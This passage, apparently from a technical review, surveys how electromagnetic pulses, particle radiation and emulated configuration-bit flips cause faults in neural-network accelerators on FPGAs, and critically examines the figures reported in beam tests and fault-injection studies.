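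Focused X-rays pass through the package and could also avoid the limit on spot size. Breier and Hou know of only one security study that used them. It targeted a single transistor, and the package did not have to be removed. Breier and Hou estimate that such equipment costs millions of dollars, which limits the threat to targets such as military systems.

### Electromagnetic pulses

Electromagnetic pulses are a cheaper way to disturb one area of a chip. Breier and Hou put the price of a common pulse generator at about $3,300 and a complete bench at around $30,000. But the coil that emits the pulse is far wider than a memory cell, so the attacker can target a region but not an individual bit.

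Hommes lists one electromagnetic attack on an FPGA, from a 2025 study by Goswami and colleagues. According to the list, the target was a Zedboard, a development board with a 28 nm AMD chip that combines a processor and an FPGA. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) reports that the weights were stored in FRAM, a memory that keeps its data without power, and that the pulses corrupted them while the system was loading the network. Accuracy on a set of small photographs fell by up to 40%, and larger networks were more resistant than small ones. A doctoral thesis on the security of such memories, *Investigation of Security Vulnerabilities in Emerging Compute Architectures*, reports the same maximum loss and adds that the pulses worked at specific regions of the chip.

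This result is weak evidence about FPGAs themselves, because the weights were corrupted while being read from FRAM, a memory that is not part of the FPGA's own circuitry. FRAM may also be unusually easy to attack. Reading an FRAM cell erases it, so the memory has to write the value back each time, and a disturbance at that moment could leave the wrong value. In *Be Write Back*, Huber and Schink carried out fault attacks on standalone FRAM chips from several manufacturers.

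The number format of the weights greatly affects how much accuracy a network loses. Breier and colleagues stored four image classifiers in a memory chip in four formats and disturbed the chip with a low-cost pulse generator. With 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point weights, a single pulse destroyed almost all accuracy. With 8-bit integers, VGG-11 still classified about 70% of images correctly, close to its normal score.

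The arithmetic explains most of this. A 32-bit floating-point number has the form

±1.m × 2^(e − 127),

where m is the fraction and e is an 8-bit exponent. For a weight of 0.5, e is 126. Flipping the top bit of e makes it 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. One such number can swamp every sum it enters. In the 8-bit format, no flip can move a weight by more than 128 steps. DPUs use 8-bit integers, so they should tolerate randomly placed errors in stored weights fairly well. The 13-bit simulation on ResNet-18 also used 8-bit weights, however, so the format offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the bits.

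The closest evidence on pulses aimed at the arithmetic comes from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB device with a dedicated neural-network processor. Hommes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bhasin and Picek fired pulses at the stick while it ran convolutional and fully connected layers. Bhasin and Picek caused repeatable misclassifications without knowing the stick's internal design, and 21% of the pulses succeeded. Like a DPU, the stick has hardware built for neural-network arithmetic, but its circuit is fixed, unlike an FPGA's.

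## Radiation beam tests and upset rates in deployed FPGAs

Natural particles strike at random, unlike laser pulses, which are aimed, so the main question about radiation is how often it makes a network fail. A modern FPGA at sea level can run for decades without a flipped bit. Researchers therefore put boards into particle beams, count the failures and scale the rate down to natural conditions. For ResNet50 on AMD's DPU, this gives about one misclassification caused by radiation per 10,000 years on one chip, or one every 39 days across a fleet of 100,000 chips.

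### From a beam to a failure rate

Much of the evidence comes from ChipIr, a beamline at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England. An accelerator fires protons at a tungsten target, which releases neutrons, and a second block of material adjusts their energies to resemble those of atmospheric neutrons. Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023), in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, report an average of 5.6 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, counting only those above 10 million electronvolts. New York at sea level gets about 13 per square centimetre per hour, so one second in the beam delivers as many of these neutrons as about 49 years there.

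The board runs its normal workload in the beam while a computer in another room checks the results and resets the board if it stops responding. Researchers then divide the number of events by the fluence, the total number of particles that arrived per square centimetre:

cross-section = events / fluence.

The cross-section is an area, which can be pictured as the size of the target a neutron has to hit to cause an event, either a flipped bit or a wrong answer. The cross-section for wrong answers is usually much smaller than for flipped bits, because most flipped bits don't change the answer.

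Agiakatsikas and colleagues first measured flipped bits on a 16 nm AMD chip. After 1.2 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm², they had counted 2,417 upsets in configuration memory and 10,118 in block RAM. Per bit, the cross-sections were 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² and 1.21 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm², so a block RAM bit was more than six times as likely to flip. (The paper equates this exposure with 1.3 million hours at sea level, but its own figures give about 9 billion hours, or a million years.)

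Multiplying a cross-section by the natural flux gives a failure rate:

failures per hour = cross-section × particles per cm² per hour.

Engineers usually quote the rate in failures per billion device-hours. The uncertainty depends largely on how many events the researchers saw. If they saw none, they can give an upper limit on the cross-section of about 3 divided by the fluence, because a chip that averaged three events over that exposure would have a 95% chance of showing at least one.

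Results from repeated tests can differ by more than these statistics suggest. Agiakatsikas and colleagues list five earlier measurements of the same chip's configuration memory, and the highest is three times the lowest.

### The DPU under neutrons

In 2021 Agiakatsikas and colleagues ran ResNet50 on a DPU in the ChipIr beam for about three hours. Agiakatsikas and colleagues counted 46 misclassifications in 5,896 runs, at a fluence of about 5.55 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per cm². The cross-section for misclassification is

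46 / (5.55 × 10¹⁰) = 8.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm².

At 13 neutrons per cm² per hour, that cross-section gives 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ misclassifications per hour, or about 11 per billion device-hours. A fleet of 100,000 devices would have one misclassification every 930 hours, or 39 days. The 95% confidence interval for the cross-section corresponds to one every 29 to 53 days.

This calculation does not use the number of runs. The 46 failures are 0.78% of the runs, but that percentage depends on the beam's strength. Halving the strength would roughly halve the percentage and leave the cross-section about the same.

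The 2023 paper describes the same test more fully and reports 89 crashes. The first paper left these out of its run count and reported that the software had run without crashing.

| Outcome | Runs | Cross-section (cm²) | Per billion device-hours at sea level | Average interval across 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 46 | 8.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11 | 39 days |
| Crash | 89 | 1.60 × 10⁻⁹ | 21 | 20 days |
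| Wrong numbers, right class | 2,886 | 5.20 × 10⁻⁸ | 676 | 15 hours |

Many of the crashes may have been unrelated to the DPU. The same researchers tested a program that tracks a camera's position and runs only on the chip's ordinary processor. Its crash cross-section was 1.03 × 10⁻⁹ cm², almost two thirds of the figure for the DPU system. The processor probably doesn't account for most of the wrong numbers, since the camera program produced them less than a hundredth as often as the DPU system.

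On a flight path at 40,000 feet and above 60 degrees latitude, the neutron flux is about 500 times that in New York at sea level. Agiakatsikas and colleagues calculate that a single DPU system there would run for an average of 87 months before a misclassification or a crash, but only four months before an error of any kind.

### How unrepaired upsets affect the estimate

During each 1.7-second DPU run, the beam caused an average of 0.14 upsets in the configuration memory and 0.55 in the block RAM that the design used, or 0.69 in total. Across all runs, that makes about 4,100 upsets, nearly 90 for every misclassification.

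The researchers had switched off scrubbing, the continual repair of configuration memory, so upsets accumulated until the next reset. Scrubbing could have corrected 1,700 upsets per minute and the beam caused only about 8, so nearly every run would have used an intact circuit if scrubbing had been on.

The two papers disagree about what made the board restart. In the first, it restarted after a misclassification or when it stopped responding. The second adds restarts when the output values were wrong but the class was right. That cannot be correct, because each restart took 38 seconds and 2,886 of them would have taken 30 hours. If only the 46 misclassifications and 89 crashes caused restarts, the board would have processed about 44 images and collected about six configuration upsets between restarts, plus any upsets that occurred during startup.

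This makes the 2,886 harmless errors hard to interpret. One flipped configuration bit could have altered the numbers in dozens of consecutive runs, and each run counted as a separate error. There may have been far fewer faults than errors, so a rate of one fault every 15 hours is probably much too high.

The 46 misclassifications do not have this problem, since each led to a reset, but some may have needed two or more upsets acting together. At sea level, the chip's programmable part gets one upset every 75 years on average, and a device that restarts occasionally would almost never have two at once. The estimate of 11 per billion device-hours may therefore be too high for ordinary use.

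In another respect, the estimate understates the problem, because it counts only the first wrong answer that each fault causes. Nobody resets a device in service after a misclassification, so the faulty circuit would keep running. At 1.7 seconds per image, it would process about 50,000 images in a day, and the fault could spoil any number of them. One failure every 39 days is therefore the rate of new faults that change a class, not the rate of wrong answers.

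### Smaller numbers and larger circuits

A smaller circuit has fewer bits for a neutron to hit. Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021), in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, tested this at Los Alamos with three versions of a network that recognised handwritten digits. The versions used 32-bit floating-point, 16-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer numbers. All three were 95% accurate without radiation and ran on the same 28 nm AMD chip.

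| Number format | Circuit size compared with 32-bit | Cross-section for any wrong output compared with 32-bit | Share of errors that changed the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| 16-bit floating point | 60% | 78% | 18% |
| 8-bit integer | 36% | 28% | 15% |

Libano and colleagues report that the 8-bit version completed more than six times as many executions between failures as the 32-bit one. They use the measure

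mean executions between failures = 1 / (cross-section × flux × time per image).

The 8-bit circuit's smaller cross-section accounts for a factor of about 3.6. The rest comes from its speed, because neutrons have less time to strike while it processes each image.

"Failure" here means any wrong number in the output, even if the class is right. The 16-bit version made fewer errors than the 32-bit version, but a larger share of them changed the class. Multiplying the last two columns shows that a neutron was about twice as likely to cause a misclassification in the 16-bit version as in the 32-bit version, and about 40% less likely in the 8-bit version. Libano and colleagues explain the 16-bit result by the sign and exponent bits, which make up 37.5% of a 16-bit number and 28% of a 32-bit one.

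How much speed contributes also depends on how people use the network. Whenever an output was wrong, Libano and colleagues ran the same image again, and the error always came back, so all the errors they saw came from persistent faults. Such faults can arise while the circuit is idle, as long as it stays loaded. If a camera delivers 30 images per second, a fast circuit is idle between images but still exposed to neutrons. The failure rate per hour then depends only on the cross-section, and the advantage of the 8-bit version shrinks from a factor of more than six to about 3.6.

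The same objection applies more strongly to their experiment on parallelism. On a 16 nm chip, they compared a minimal 8-bit circuit, with one arithmetic unit per layer, to one that did all of a layer's operations at once. The parallel circuit was 130 times larger and had 133 times the cross-section, but it was more than 1,000 times faster, so it completed over seven times as many images between failures. Libano and colleagues conclude that accelerators should be as parallel as possible. This is good advice for processing a batch of images and then reloading the chip, but in a camera with a fixed frame rate, the parallel circuit would fail 133 times as often.

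The chip affected sensitivity more than the number format did. The minimal 8-bit circuit was about ten times less sensitive on the 16 nm chip than on the 28 nm one. AMD's tests, which Agiakatsikas and colleagues cite, found a twentyfold reduction per configuration bit between these two generations.

Libano and colleagues acknowledge that a network for handwritten digits may not represent larger ones. Their two parallelism designs also used no DSP blocks, unlike a DPU.

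Some networks use fewer than 8 bits. *Assessing the reliability of FPGA-Based Quantised Neural Networks under Neutron Irradiation* (Souvatzoglou, Agiakatsikas and colleagues, 2024) tested networks built with FINN, an open-source tool from AMD's research labs, in the ChipIr neutron beam. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2021) found that about 0.2% of flips in essential configuration bits caused a misclassification in emulated tests on a FINN network with 1-bit weights.

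Combining that percentage with the beam measurements gives an approximate failure rate. Multiplying the circuit's 1.94 million essential bits by 0.002 and by the measured 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² per bit gives about 7 × 10⁻¹³ cm², less than a thousandth of the DPU's cross-section for misclassification. Much of the difference comes from size, since the DPU had about 30 times as many essential bits. The DPU's figure also includes upsets in block RAM, which this calculation leaves out, and its network had a much harder task.

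### A spiking network on a flash-based FPGA

On an SRAM-based FPGA, a wrong answer during a beam test could come from a changed weight or a changed circuit. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) used a flash-based PolarFire FPGA to rule out circuit changes. The chip ran ODIN, an open-source processor for spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses. ODIN can also learn while it runs by adjusting its weights according to the neurons' activity.

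The network recognised handwritten digits with about 82% accuracy, which stayed stable with and without learning in runs of 6,000 images lasting about 20 minutes each. Over the 21 short runs without learning, Nijsink and colleagues counted 492 flipped bits in the weight memory, corresponding to a cross-section of 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm² for the whole memory of 262,144 bits, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit. The per-bit figure is about 13 times that of block RAM on the SRAM-based 16 nm AMD chip.

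The test used ten of ODIN's neurons, so only 3.9% of the weight memory mattered. That portion had about three bit flips per hour in the beam. To study longer exposures, the researchers simulated flips at the measured rate and gave the learning version a round of training after each period.

Learning made little difference when a period represented 20 hours of beam time. With 120-hour periods, it tended to preserve more accuracy after several periods, although accuracy could drop early on with or without it. But 120 hours in that beam correspond to about 17 million years at sea level, or 35,000 years at 500 times the sea-level flux, and cause about 360 flips in the 10,240 bits that matter. No device on the ground or in an aeroplane will ever get enough exposure for learning to help. Space can be much harsher, but a satellite would also need to accumulate hundreds of flips before learning helped.

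Nijsink and colleagues propose learning as a cheaper alternative to storing every weight three times and taking the majority value.

| Version of ODIN | Lookup tables | Flip-flops | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62,000 | 53,000 | 36 KB |
| With learning | 75,000 | 59,000 | 36 KB |
| With tripled memory | 65,000 | 53,000 | 108 KB |

Learning uses 21% more lookup tables and 11% more flip-flops, while tripling uses three times the memory, so learning takes less area on a chip that is mostly memory. However, tripled memory gives the correct weight immediately after a flip, whereas learning may eventually find a different weight that works about as well. That would be unacceptable to an owner who wants the network to compute exactly the intended function. Constant learning also changes the weights, so they cannot be checked against a stored copy.

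Nijsink and colleagues ran 60,000 images in the beam six times, and each run took more than four hours. In two of the runs, accuracy suddenly fell by a large amount, which the simulations had not predicted. Simulated flips caused gradual losses, and at three flips per hour, each run should have had only about 14 flips in the weights that mattered. Nijsink and colleagues suggest that faults outside the weight memory were responsible. They had tripled the communication circuits, but ODIN also stores the state of its neurons and has its own control logic.

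All six long runs had learning switched on because there was not enough beam time to test both versions. The sudden losses might have happened without learning, or the learning circuit might have caused them by turning one error into many wrong weight updates. Until somebody repeats the long runs without learning, the argument for using it depends on simulations that leave out the worst failures seen in the beam.

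### Silent errors on a data bus

A flash-based configuration also removes the faults that occur when a flipped routing bit slows a signal. Darvishi measured such delays in a neutron test of a 16 nm SRAM-based chip at TRIUMF, a laboratory in Canada. The test ran data transfers rather than a neural network, using AXI, the type of on-chip connection that also links a DPU to the processor and external memory.

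Darvishi recorded 2.48 million correct transfers and 53 failures. The transfer stalled in 21 of the failures, the bus reported an error in 14, and the transfer delivered wrong data without a warning in 18. A system that checks only for stalls and error messages would have missed those 18, a third of the failures. The fluence was 6 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per cm², so the silent errors have a cross-section of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². At sea level, that would be about four silent errors per billion device-hours.

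Darvishi's main claim is that silent errors tend to follow delays in the wiring. Four silent errors came within a set time after one of the eight delay events, so Darvishi puts the probability of a silent error after a delay event at 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.375 for stalls and 0.25 for reported errors.

Altogether, 9 of the 53 failures (17%) fell within the time windows, but the paper gives neither the length of the windows nor a chance rate, so these numbers mean little. Failures scattered at random would be expected to give the same result if the windows covered 17% of the exposure, whereas the association would be strong if they covered only 2%. The paper's text also describes one sensor as stable during the exposure, but a summary table lists a delay event for it. This discrepancy matters because there are only eight events.

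Darvishi explains that limited funding kept the beam time short. How often a wiring delay leads to a silent error remains unknown.

### Protons and networks in space

*FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (2025) describes several neural networks that satellites can use to detect clouds in images. Without any radiation, one of them reached 91.8% accuracy on an ordinary processor but only 64% on an FPGA with too little memory. A radiation test therefore has to compare the irradiated FPGA with the same FPGA outside the beam.

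Protons are a major part of the radiation in space. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a small image classifier under proton irradiation on an Ultra96-V2 board with a 16 nm AMD chip. The classifier ran on Tensil, an open-source accelerator, with no added protection. It classified ten images in random order, in blocks of 100 runs, and the system reloaded the circuit and weights between blocks.

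Memon and colleagues saw seven interruptions and two episodes of wrong answers at proton energies of 20 to 58 million electronvolts. Restarting a program fixed two of the interruptions, and restarting the board fixed four. The remaining one ended only after the operators stopped the beam and switched the power off and on.

The longer episode of wrong answers is an example of silent data corruption. The first 61 answers in the block were correct, and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the program reported no error, and the power readings before and after the runs were normal, so a monitor that checked only whether the system was running would not have detected the problem.

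A single wrong value could produce this pattern. If a fault raised the learned offset for "bird" in the last layer, that class would score high for every picture. Memon and colleagues list this as one possibility, along with a stuck arithmetic unit and a damaged instruction stream that skips layers. Reloading the circuit and weights should have cleared all three, but the next block failed to finish. If the same fault caused that failure, it must have been somewhere the reload did not reach. The log contains too little information to determine the cause.

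Memon and colleagues counted this episode as one event, but counting every wrong answer would have given 39. They describe an earlier neutron test by Sabogal and colleagues, who also counted consecutive errors as one and repaired part of the configuration during the test. That test produced 25 errors at a fluence of 3.49 × 10¹¹ neutrons per cm², a cross-section of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ cm². The DPU's cross-section for any wrong output was more than 700 times as large. The accelerators and networks differed, but repeated counting and the lack of repair in the DPU test probably account for much of the gap.

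All nine of Memon's events began under a wide beam that also covered the board's external memory, which had no error correction. A narrower beam aimed at the chip caused none. The memory may have been the weak point, but every wide-beam run came after the narrow-beam runs, when the board had already absorbed more radiation. Only 62 of the 92 blocks have recorded answers, so other silent errors may have gone unnoticed.

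These results do not translate directly into a failure rate in orbit. The number and energy of the particles depend on the orbit and on the Sun, so there is no single reference figure like the 13 neutrons per hour. Space also contains heavy ions, atomic nuclei that free much more charge along their paths than protons do, so a chip that performs well under protons still needs a separate heavy-ion test. Memon and colleagues cite a 2025 heavy-ion test in which Benevenuti's team studied image classifiers built with FINN.

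### Projections and counts for large fleets

Agiakatsikas and colleagues also cite Keller and Wirthlin's projection that neutrons would cause a failure somewhere in a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 FPGAs in Denver every 0.5 to 11 days, depending on the workload.

The DPU figures are compatible with this. Denver is about 1,600 metres above sea level, and neutrons are several times as common there as in New York. If the factor is four, 100,000 DPUs in Denver would have a misclassification about every 10 days, and a misclassification or a crash about every three days. The agreement is only rough, because the two estimates are for different workloads and may define failure differently.

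Both estimates are projections, calculated by multiplying cross-sections by a natural flux and a number of devices. In a field count, the operator of a fleet instead logs every configuration upset that the chips detect and divides the total by the hours they have run. Microsoft, Amazon and Baidu have enough devices for this, since Agiakatsikas and colleagues describe such companies as using hundreds of thousands of FPGAs.

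The beam results imply that a fleet of 100,000 chips like the one tested at ChipIr, all at sea level, should log a configuration upset about every 38 hours. The rate should be higher for older chips and for data centres at higher altitudes. Counting upsets in Microsoft's servers could therefore confirm or correct the first step of the projection, from neutrons to flipped bits.

It could not test the second step, from flipped bits to wrong answers. A log of upsets does not show which of them changed a network's output, and silent errors are not logged. The operator would have to run inputs with known answers on the fleet and record every mismatch to count silent errors. At 11 misclassifications per billion device-hours, even 100,000 devices would produce fewer than ten in a year.

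## Tests that flip configuration bits on purpose

Researchers can emulate an upset without radiation by flipping a configuration bit. Unlike in a beam test, they know exactly which bit is wrong. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out that beam tests are more realistic but reveal little about how a fault spreads through an accelerator, because few of the chip's internal signals are visible from outside.

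### How a trial works

*Emulating Radiation-Induced Multicell Upset Patterns in SRAM FPGAs With Fault Injection* (Pérez-Celis, Thurlow and Wirthlin, 2021) describes the usual routine. The test system flips a bit in configuration memory, runs the design on test inputs, looks for failures, repairs the bit and logs the result. For a neural network, the inputs are images, and the system compares the classes and confidences with those from a fault-free run.

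The speed of these tests depends on how they flip the bit. The FPGA has an access port that can rewrite a small block of configuration memory without changing the rest. Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability*, used such a port to inject about 11 million faults into two small digit-recognition networks, with 100 images per fault.

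Buccellato and colleagues instead altered the configuration file and reloaded the whole circuit. They report about 10.5 seconds per trial, or roughly six faults per minute on one board. The neutron test of the DPU was faster, at about eight configuration upsets per minute, but it lasted only three hours and its upsets accumulated at unknown locations. Tests that alter the configuration file can run for weeks on several boards, with one known fault at a time on each.

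The 10.5-second figure is probably too low. It includes 0.9 seconds for running the network, but Ordoñez and Yang measured 8.5 ms per image for ResNet50 on the same type of board, or more than four seconds for 500 images.

Even emulation rarely covers every bit, so researchers test a random sample. If a share p of n sampled faults has some effect, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

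With 5,000 faults and a share of 14%, the margin is about one percentage point.

### Fourteen networks on a DPU

Buccellato and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, with 3.5 million to 144 million weights, on three KV260 boards running the largest DPU version. AMD hides the DPU's design, so they used a tool called PyXEL to work out which part of configuration memory the DPU occupies. They picked 5,000 random bits from that part to flip, and tested every network on the same 500 images under each of these faults.

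Of these faults, 86.07% had no visible effect on any image. Another 0.28% changed only confidences, 5.92% changed the predicted class for up to 10% of the images, and 6.61% changed it for more than 10%. The remaining 1.12% stopped the device. Most faults had no visible effect because many configuration bits control no active logic, even in parts of the chip that the design uses.

How much damage a flip did depended on what the bit controlled. Flips in the wiring caused strong degradation (more than 10% of images misclassified) in 13.2% of cases and medium degradation in 3.9%. Flips in lookup tables caused strong degradation in 3.3% of cases and medium degradation in 11.4%. This is likely because a flipped lookup-table bit gives a wrong output for only one combination of inputs, whereas a broken wire can corrupt a signal whatever the data.

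The crash figures are inconsistent. No type of resource had a crash rate above 0.7%, so the overall rate cannot be 1.12% if it is an average over the same faults.

The pattern of damage was similar in all 14 networks, and Buccellato and colleagues conclude that the DPU's response to faults is mostly independent of the network. This makes sense because every layer of every network runs in turn on the same circuit. However, all the networks received the same faults, which also made their results more alike and means that the averages are based on 5,000 different faults, not 70,000.

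Two theses on AMD's newer Versal chips report somewhat lower failure rates. *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal* (Brown, 2026) reports that up to 9% of injected faults caused a hang or silent data corruption when an object detector ran on a DPU. The rate varied with the DPU's configuration and the size of the model, which suggests that it is not completely independent of the network. *Radiation Effects on the AMD Versal Running an Automatic Modulation Classification Model* (Howe, 2026) reports a rate of 8.05% for a network that identifies types of radio signal.

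### Do software tests understate the danger?

Most researchers inject faults directly into the network in software rather than in the hardware. This is easier, but *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) notes that it ignores how the hardware divides the data and operations. To see how much this matters, Buccellato and colleagues ran two software tests on the same 14 networks. They flipped a random bit of a random weight in one test and forced a bit in a layer's output (its activations) to 1 in the other. Each test used 5,000 faults per network and the same 500 images.

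| Outcome | Configuration bits, on the DPU | Weights, in software | Activations, in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible effect | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Only confidences changed | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of images changed class | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% changed class | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Device stopped | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong degradation, as a share of all visible faults | 47% | 25% | 8% |
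| Strong degradation, as a share of faults that changed any class | 53% | 51% | 34% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software tests tend to underestimate the impact of faults. The second-to-last row supports this, since faults with any visible effect were much more likely to be severe on the hardware than in the software test. But a randomly chosen weight bit was almost four times as likely to cause strong degradation as a randomly chosen configuration bit, so by that measure the software test overestimated the impact.

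The comparison also mixes number formats, since the DPU used 8-bit integers and the software models used 32-bit floating-point numbers. In the 32-bit format, 23 bits hold the fraction, and flipping the lowest of them changes a weight by about one part in ten million. The fault counts as visible if this changes a confidence score at all, even many decimal places down. The DPU rounds each layer's results to 8 bits, which would remove most errors this small.

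Trivial errors therefore inflate the number of visible faults in software and make the average fault look milder. The last row of the table excludes them by counting only faults that changed the class of at least one image. The difference between configuration and weight faults then almost disappears, although activation faults still look milder.

The number format also works in the opposite direction. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) shows mathematically that the worst error from one flip grows exponentially with the number of bits in an integer, but doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits in a floating-point number. Breier and colleagues saw this in practice when their electromagnetic pulses ruined floating-point networks but did far less harm to 8-bit ones. Buccellato and colleagues did not test flips in the weight bits of 8-bit models. Such flips would probably have caused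 fewer severe failures and fewer trivial ones, so the effect on the ratio is hard to guess.

Even for floating-point weights, a 25% rate of strong degradation is surprisingly high. Most weights are smaller than 2, and only the top exponent bit, one bit in 32 or about 3%, can make such a weight enormous. The method seems to pick a group of parameters first and then one number within it, so it may have hit small but influential groups unusually often. The tests behind this column of the table need to be repeated before anyone relies on the results.

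Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that circuit faults can be severe in 8-bit networks in *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*. They simulated the gates of a small processor's multiplier and forced one wire at a time to a constant 0 or 1. Two 8-bit numbers have only 65,536 possible combinations, so they calculated every faulty product in advance and looked it up while the network ran. Across 1,174 faults, average accuracy on a ten-class photo task fell by 72.7 percentage points, to about 19%. Most faults either had little effect or reduced accuracy to chance level.

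That loss would probably be much smaller on a DPU. The small processor sends every multiplication through the same multiplier, whereas the largest DPU does 2,048 multiply-and-add steps in parallel, so one bad multiplier would spoil only a small fraction of the products. But the experiment shows that the 8-bit format offers little protection when the same circuit fault repeats throughout the calculation, which flipping one weight cannot imitate.

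Buccellato and colleagues are right that software tests miss an important class of faults, including every crash, but their results are not enough to conclude that software tests understate the danger in general. They suggest that software tests could still be a good approximation for faults that corrupt data rather than the circuit.

A compromise is to simulate only part of the hardware in detail. *ENFOR-SA* (2026) describes a tool that simulates the arithmetic array at circuit level only for the part of the calculation that receives the fault, and runs the rest as ordinary software. The tool was on average 569 times as fast as simulating the whole chip and 6% slower than a pure software test. However, it needs a description of the circuit, which AMD does not publish for the DPU.

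### A 1-bit network, layer by layer

A FINN design, unlike a DPU, gives each layer its own hardware, so Souvatzoglou and colleagues could compare layers. Their network had 1-bit weights and recognised handwritten digits with about 93% accuracy. They placed each layer in a separate region of the chip and flipped 194,031 essential configuration bits, one at a time. In simulation, they injected about 1.5 million more faults by flipping the value of every flip-flop at each of the 235 clock cycles needed to process one image.

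| Layer | Configuration: wrong numbers, right class | Configuration: crash | Configuration: wrong class | Flip-flops: wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 3.42% | 1.18% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| Hidden layer 1 | 6.10% | 1.48% | 0.21% | 0.00% |
| Hidden layer 2 | 5.94% | 1.29% | 0.18% | 0.02% |
| Hidden layer 3 | 3.45% | 1.23% | 0.26% | 0.03% |
| Output layer | 1.57% | 0.56% | 0.19% | 0.00% |

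The layers differ clearly in how often a flipped configuration bit causes a harmless error, but hardly at all in how often it causes a misclassification. The gap between misclassification rates of 0.18% and 0.26% is within the margin of error for samples of this size. This evidence gives little reason to protect one layer's configuration before another's, except that the input layer has the most essential bits.

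With flip-flops, by contrast, most of the misclassifications came from the input layer. Many of these came from a single 32-bit register that holds the memory addresses of the weights. An error there makes the layer read the wrong weights. Without that register, the input layer's misclassification rate falls from 0.45% to 0.04%.

Flips in the output layer's flip-flops almost never caused problems, although Ordoñez and Yang found the last layer the most vulnerable to clock glitches. Timing explains most of the difference. The output layer works for only 3 of the 235 cycles, so a flip at a random moment nearly always happens while it is idle, whereas an attacker who controls a glitch can time it for those cycles.

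The 1-bit network's results are not directly comparable with the DPU's, although the network looks far more robust. Souvatzoglou and colleagues ran one image per fault, while the DPU tests ran 500 images per fault and found that 12.5% of faults changed the class of at least one. A fault that causes one misclassification in 500 images would be counted in the DPU tests but almost always missed in the 1-bit network's.

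### Several bits at once

All the configuration tests above flipped single bits. Du, Azimi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Network Implementation on SRAM-based FPGA*, warn that one particle can upset several configuration bits and that tests need to allow for this. Multiple flips also matter in stored data, where *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2020) reports that weights and activations differ in their sensitivity to single and multiple upsets, especially in the first five layers.

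Pérez-Celis and colleagues used data from an earlier neutron test in which 30% of upset events involved more than one cell. They extracted the upset patterns from the data and wrote them into a chip, which revealed three times as many failures as single-bit tests did. They also injected the bits of each harmful pattern one by one to confirm that the combination caused the failure.

The tested circuits were 256 copies of a simple state machine, not neural networks, and most versions used triple modular redundancy, which runs three copies of a circuit and takes the majority answer. This design survives most single flips, so multiple flips cause a large share of its failures. An unprotected accelerator already fails from single flips, so the increase from multiple flips would probably be smaller.

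Multiple upsets can be even more common in space. In *Multiple Cell Upsets in the Configuration RAM of a 7-nm FinFET SoC*, Mayo, Durán and colleagues fired heavy ions at a Versal chip. They counted 1,028 single-bit events and 1,071 two-bit events with the ions that deposited the most energy, and 874 and 146 with ions that deposited much less. They call it unrealistic to emulate only single flips on such a chip. The bits in about 90% of the pairs were exactly 3,200 positions apart in the configuration data, so a tester could imitate most pairs by flipping two bits at that spacing.

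Separate upsets that accumulate over time, by contrast, are scattered over the chip. Sraw and Deepak (2021), in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems*, injected up to 16 random errors per run into an FPGA accelerator. More than 90% of single errors had no effect. With 16 errors, about 70% of an object detector's results differed from normal, compared with about 35% for ResNet.

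### What emulation leaves out

Emulation changes stored bits, so it cannot reproduce a brief voltage pulse in the logic. According to Pérez-Celis and colleagues, users also cannot access some of the chip's internal bits. Mayo and colleagues say that emulation is also difficult for block RAM. The DPU test flipped bits that control the connections to block RAM, with no visible effect, but it did not flip bits in the weights and intermediate values stored there.

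The timing of the fault is also artificial. Buccellato and colleagues loaded the wrong bit before the network started, and Souvatzoglou and colleagues injected it before each image. A particle can strike halfway through a calculation, after the accelerator has already computed some results correctly.

A configuration test also does not show what a clock glitch or a voltage drop would do, because those cause timing faults without changing the configuration. Routing delays are a partial exception, because some emulated flips slow a signal on a real chip just as an upset would. Darvishi therefore combined emulation with a neutron beam, using emulation to repeat chosen disturbances and find sensitive regions. A test at normal voltage can still miss such a delay if the signal has enough timing margin.

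Emulation also doesn't measure how often faults occur, so the cross-section per bit has to come from a beam test, as in the earlier estimate for the 1-bit network. Libano and colleagues made the same kind of estimate to compare an ordinary digit-recognition network with one whose convolutional layers had 1-bit weights. The second network had a 39% smaller cross-section for errors of any kind, but 38% of its errors changed the predicted class, compared with 26% for the ordinary network. Multiplying these figures gives a cross-section for misclassification only about 11% smaller than the ordinary network's.

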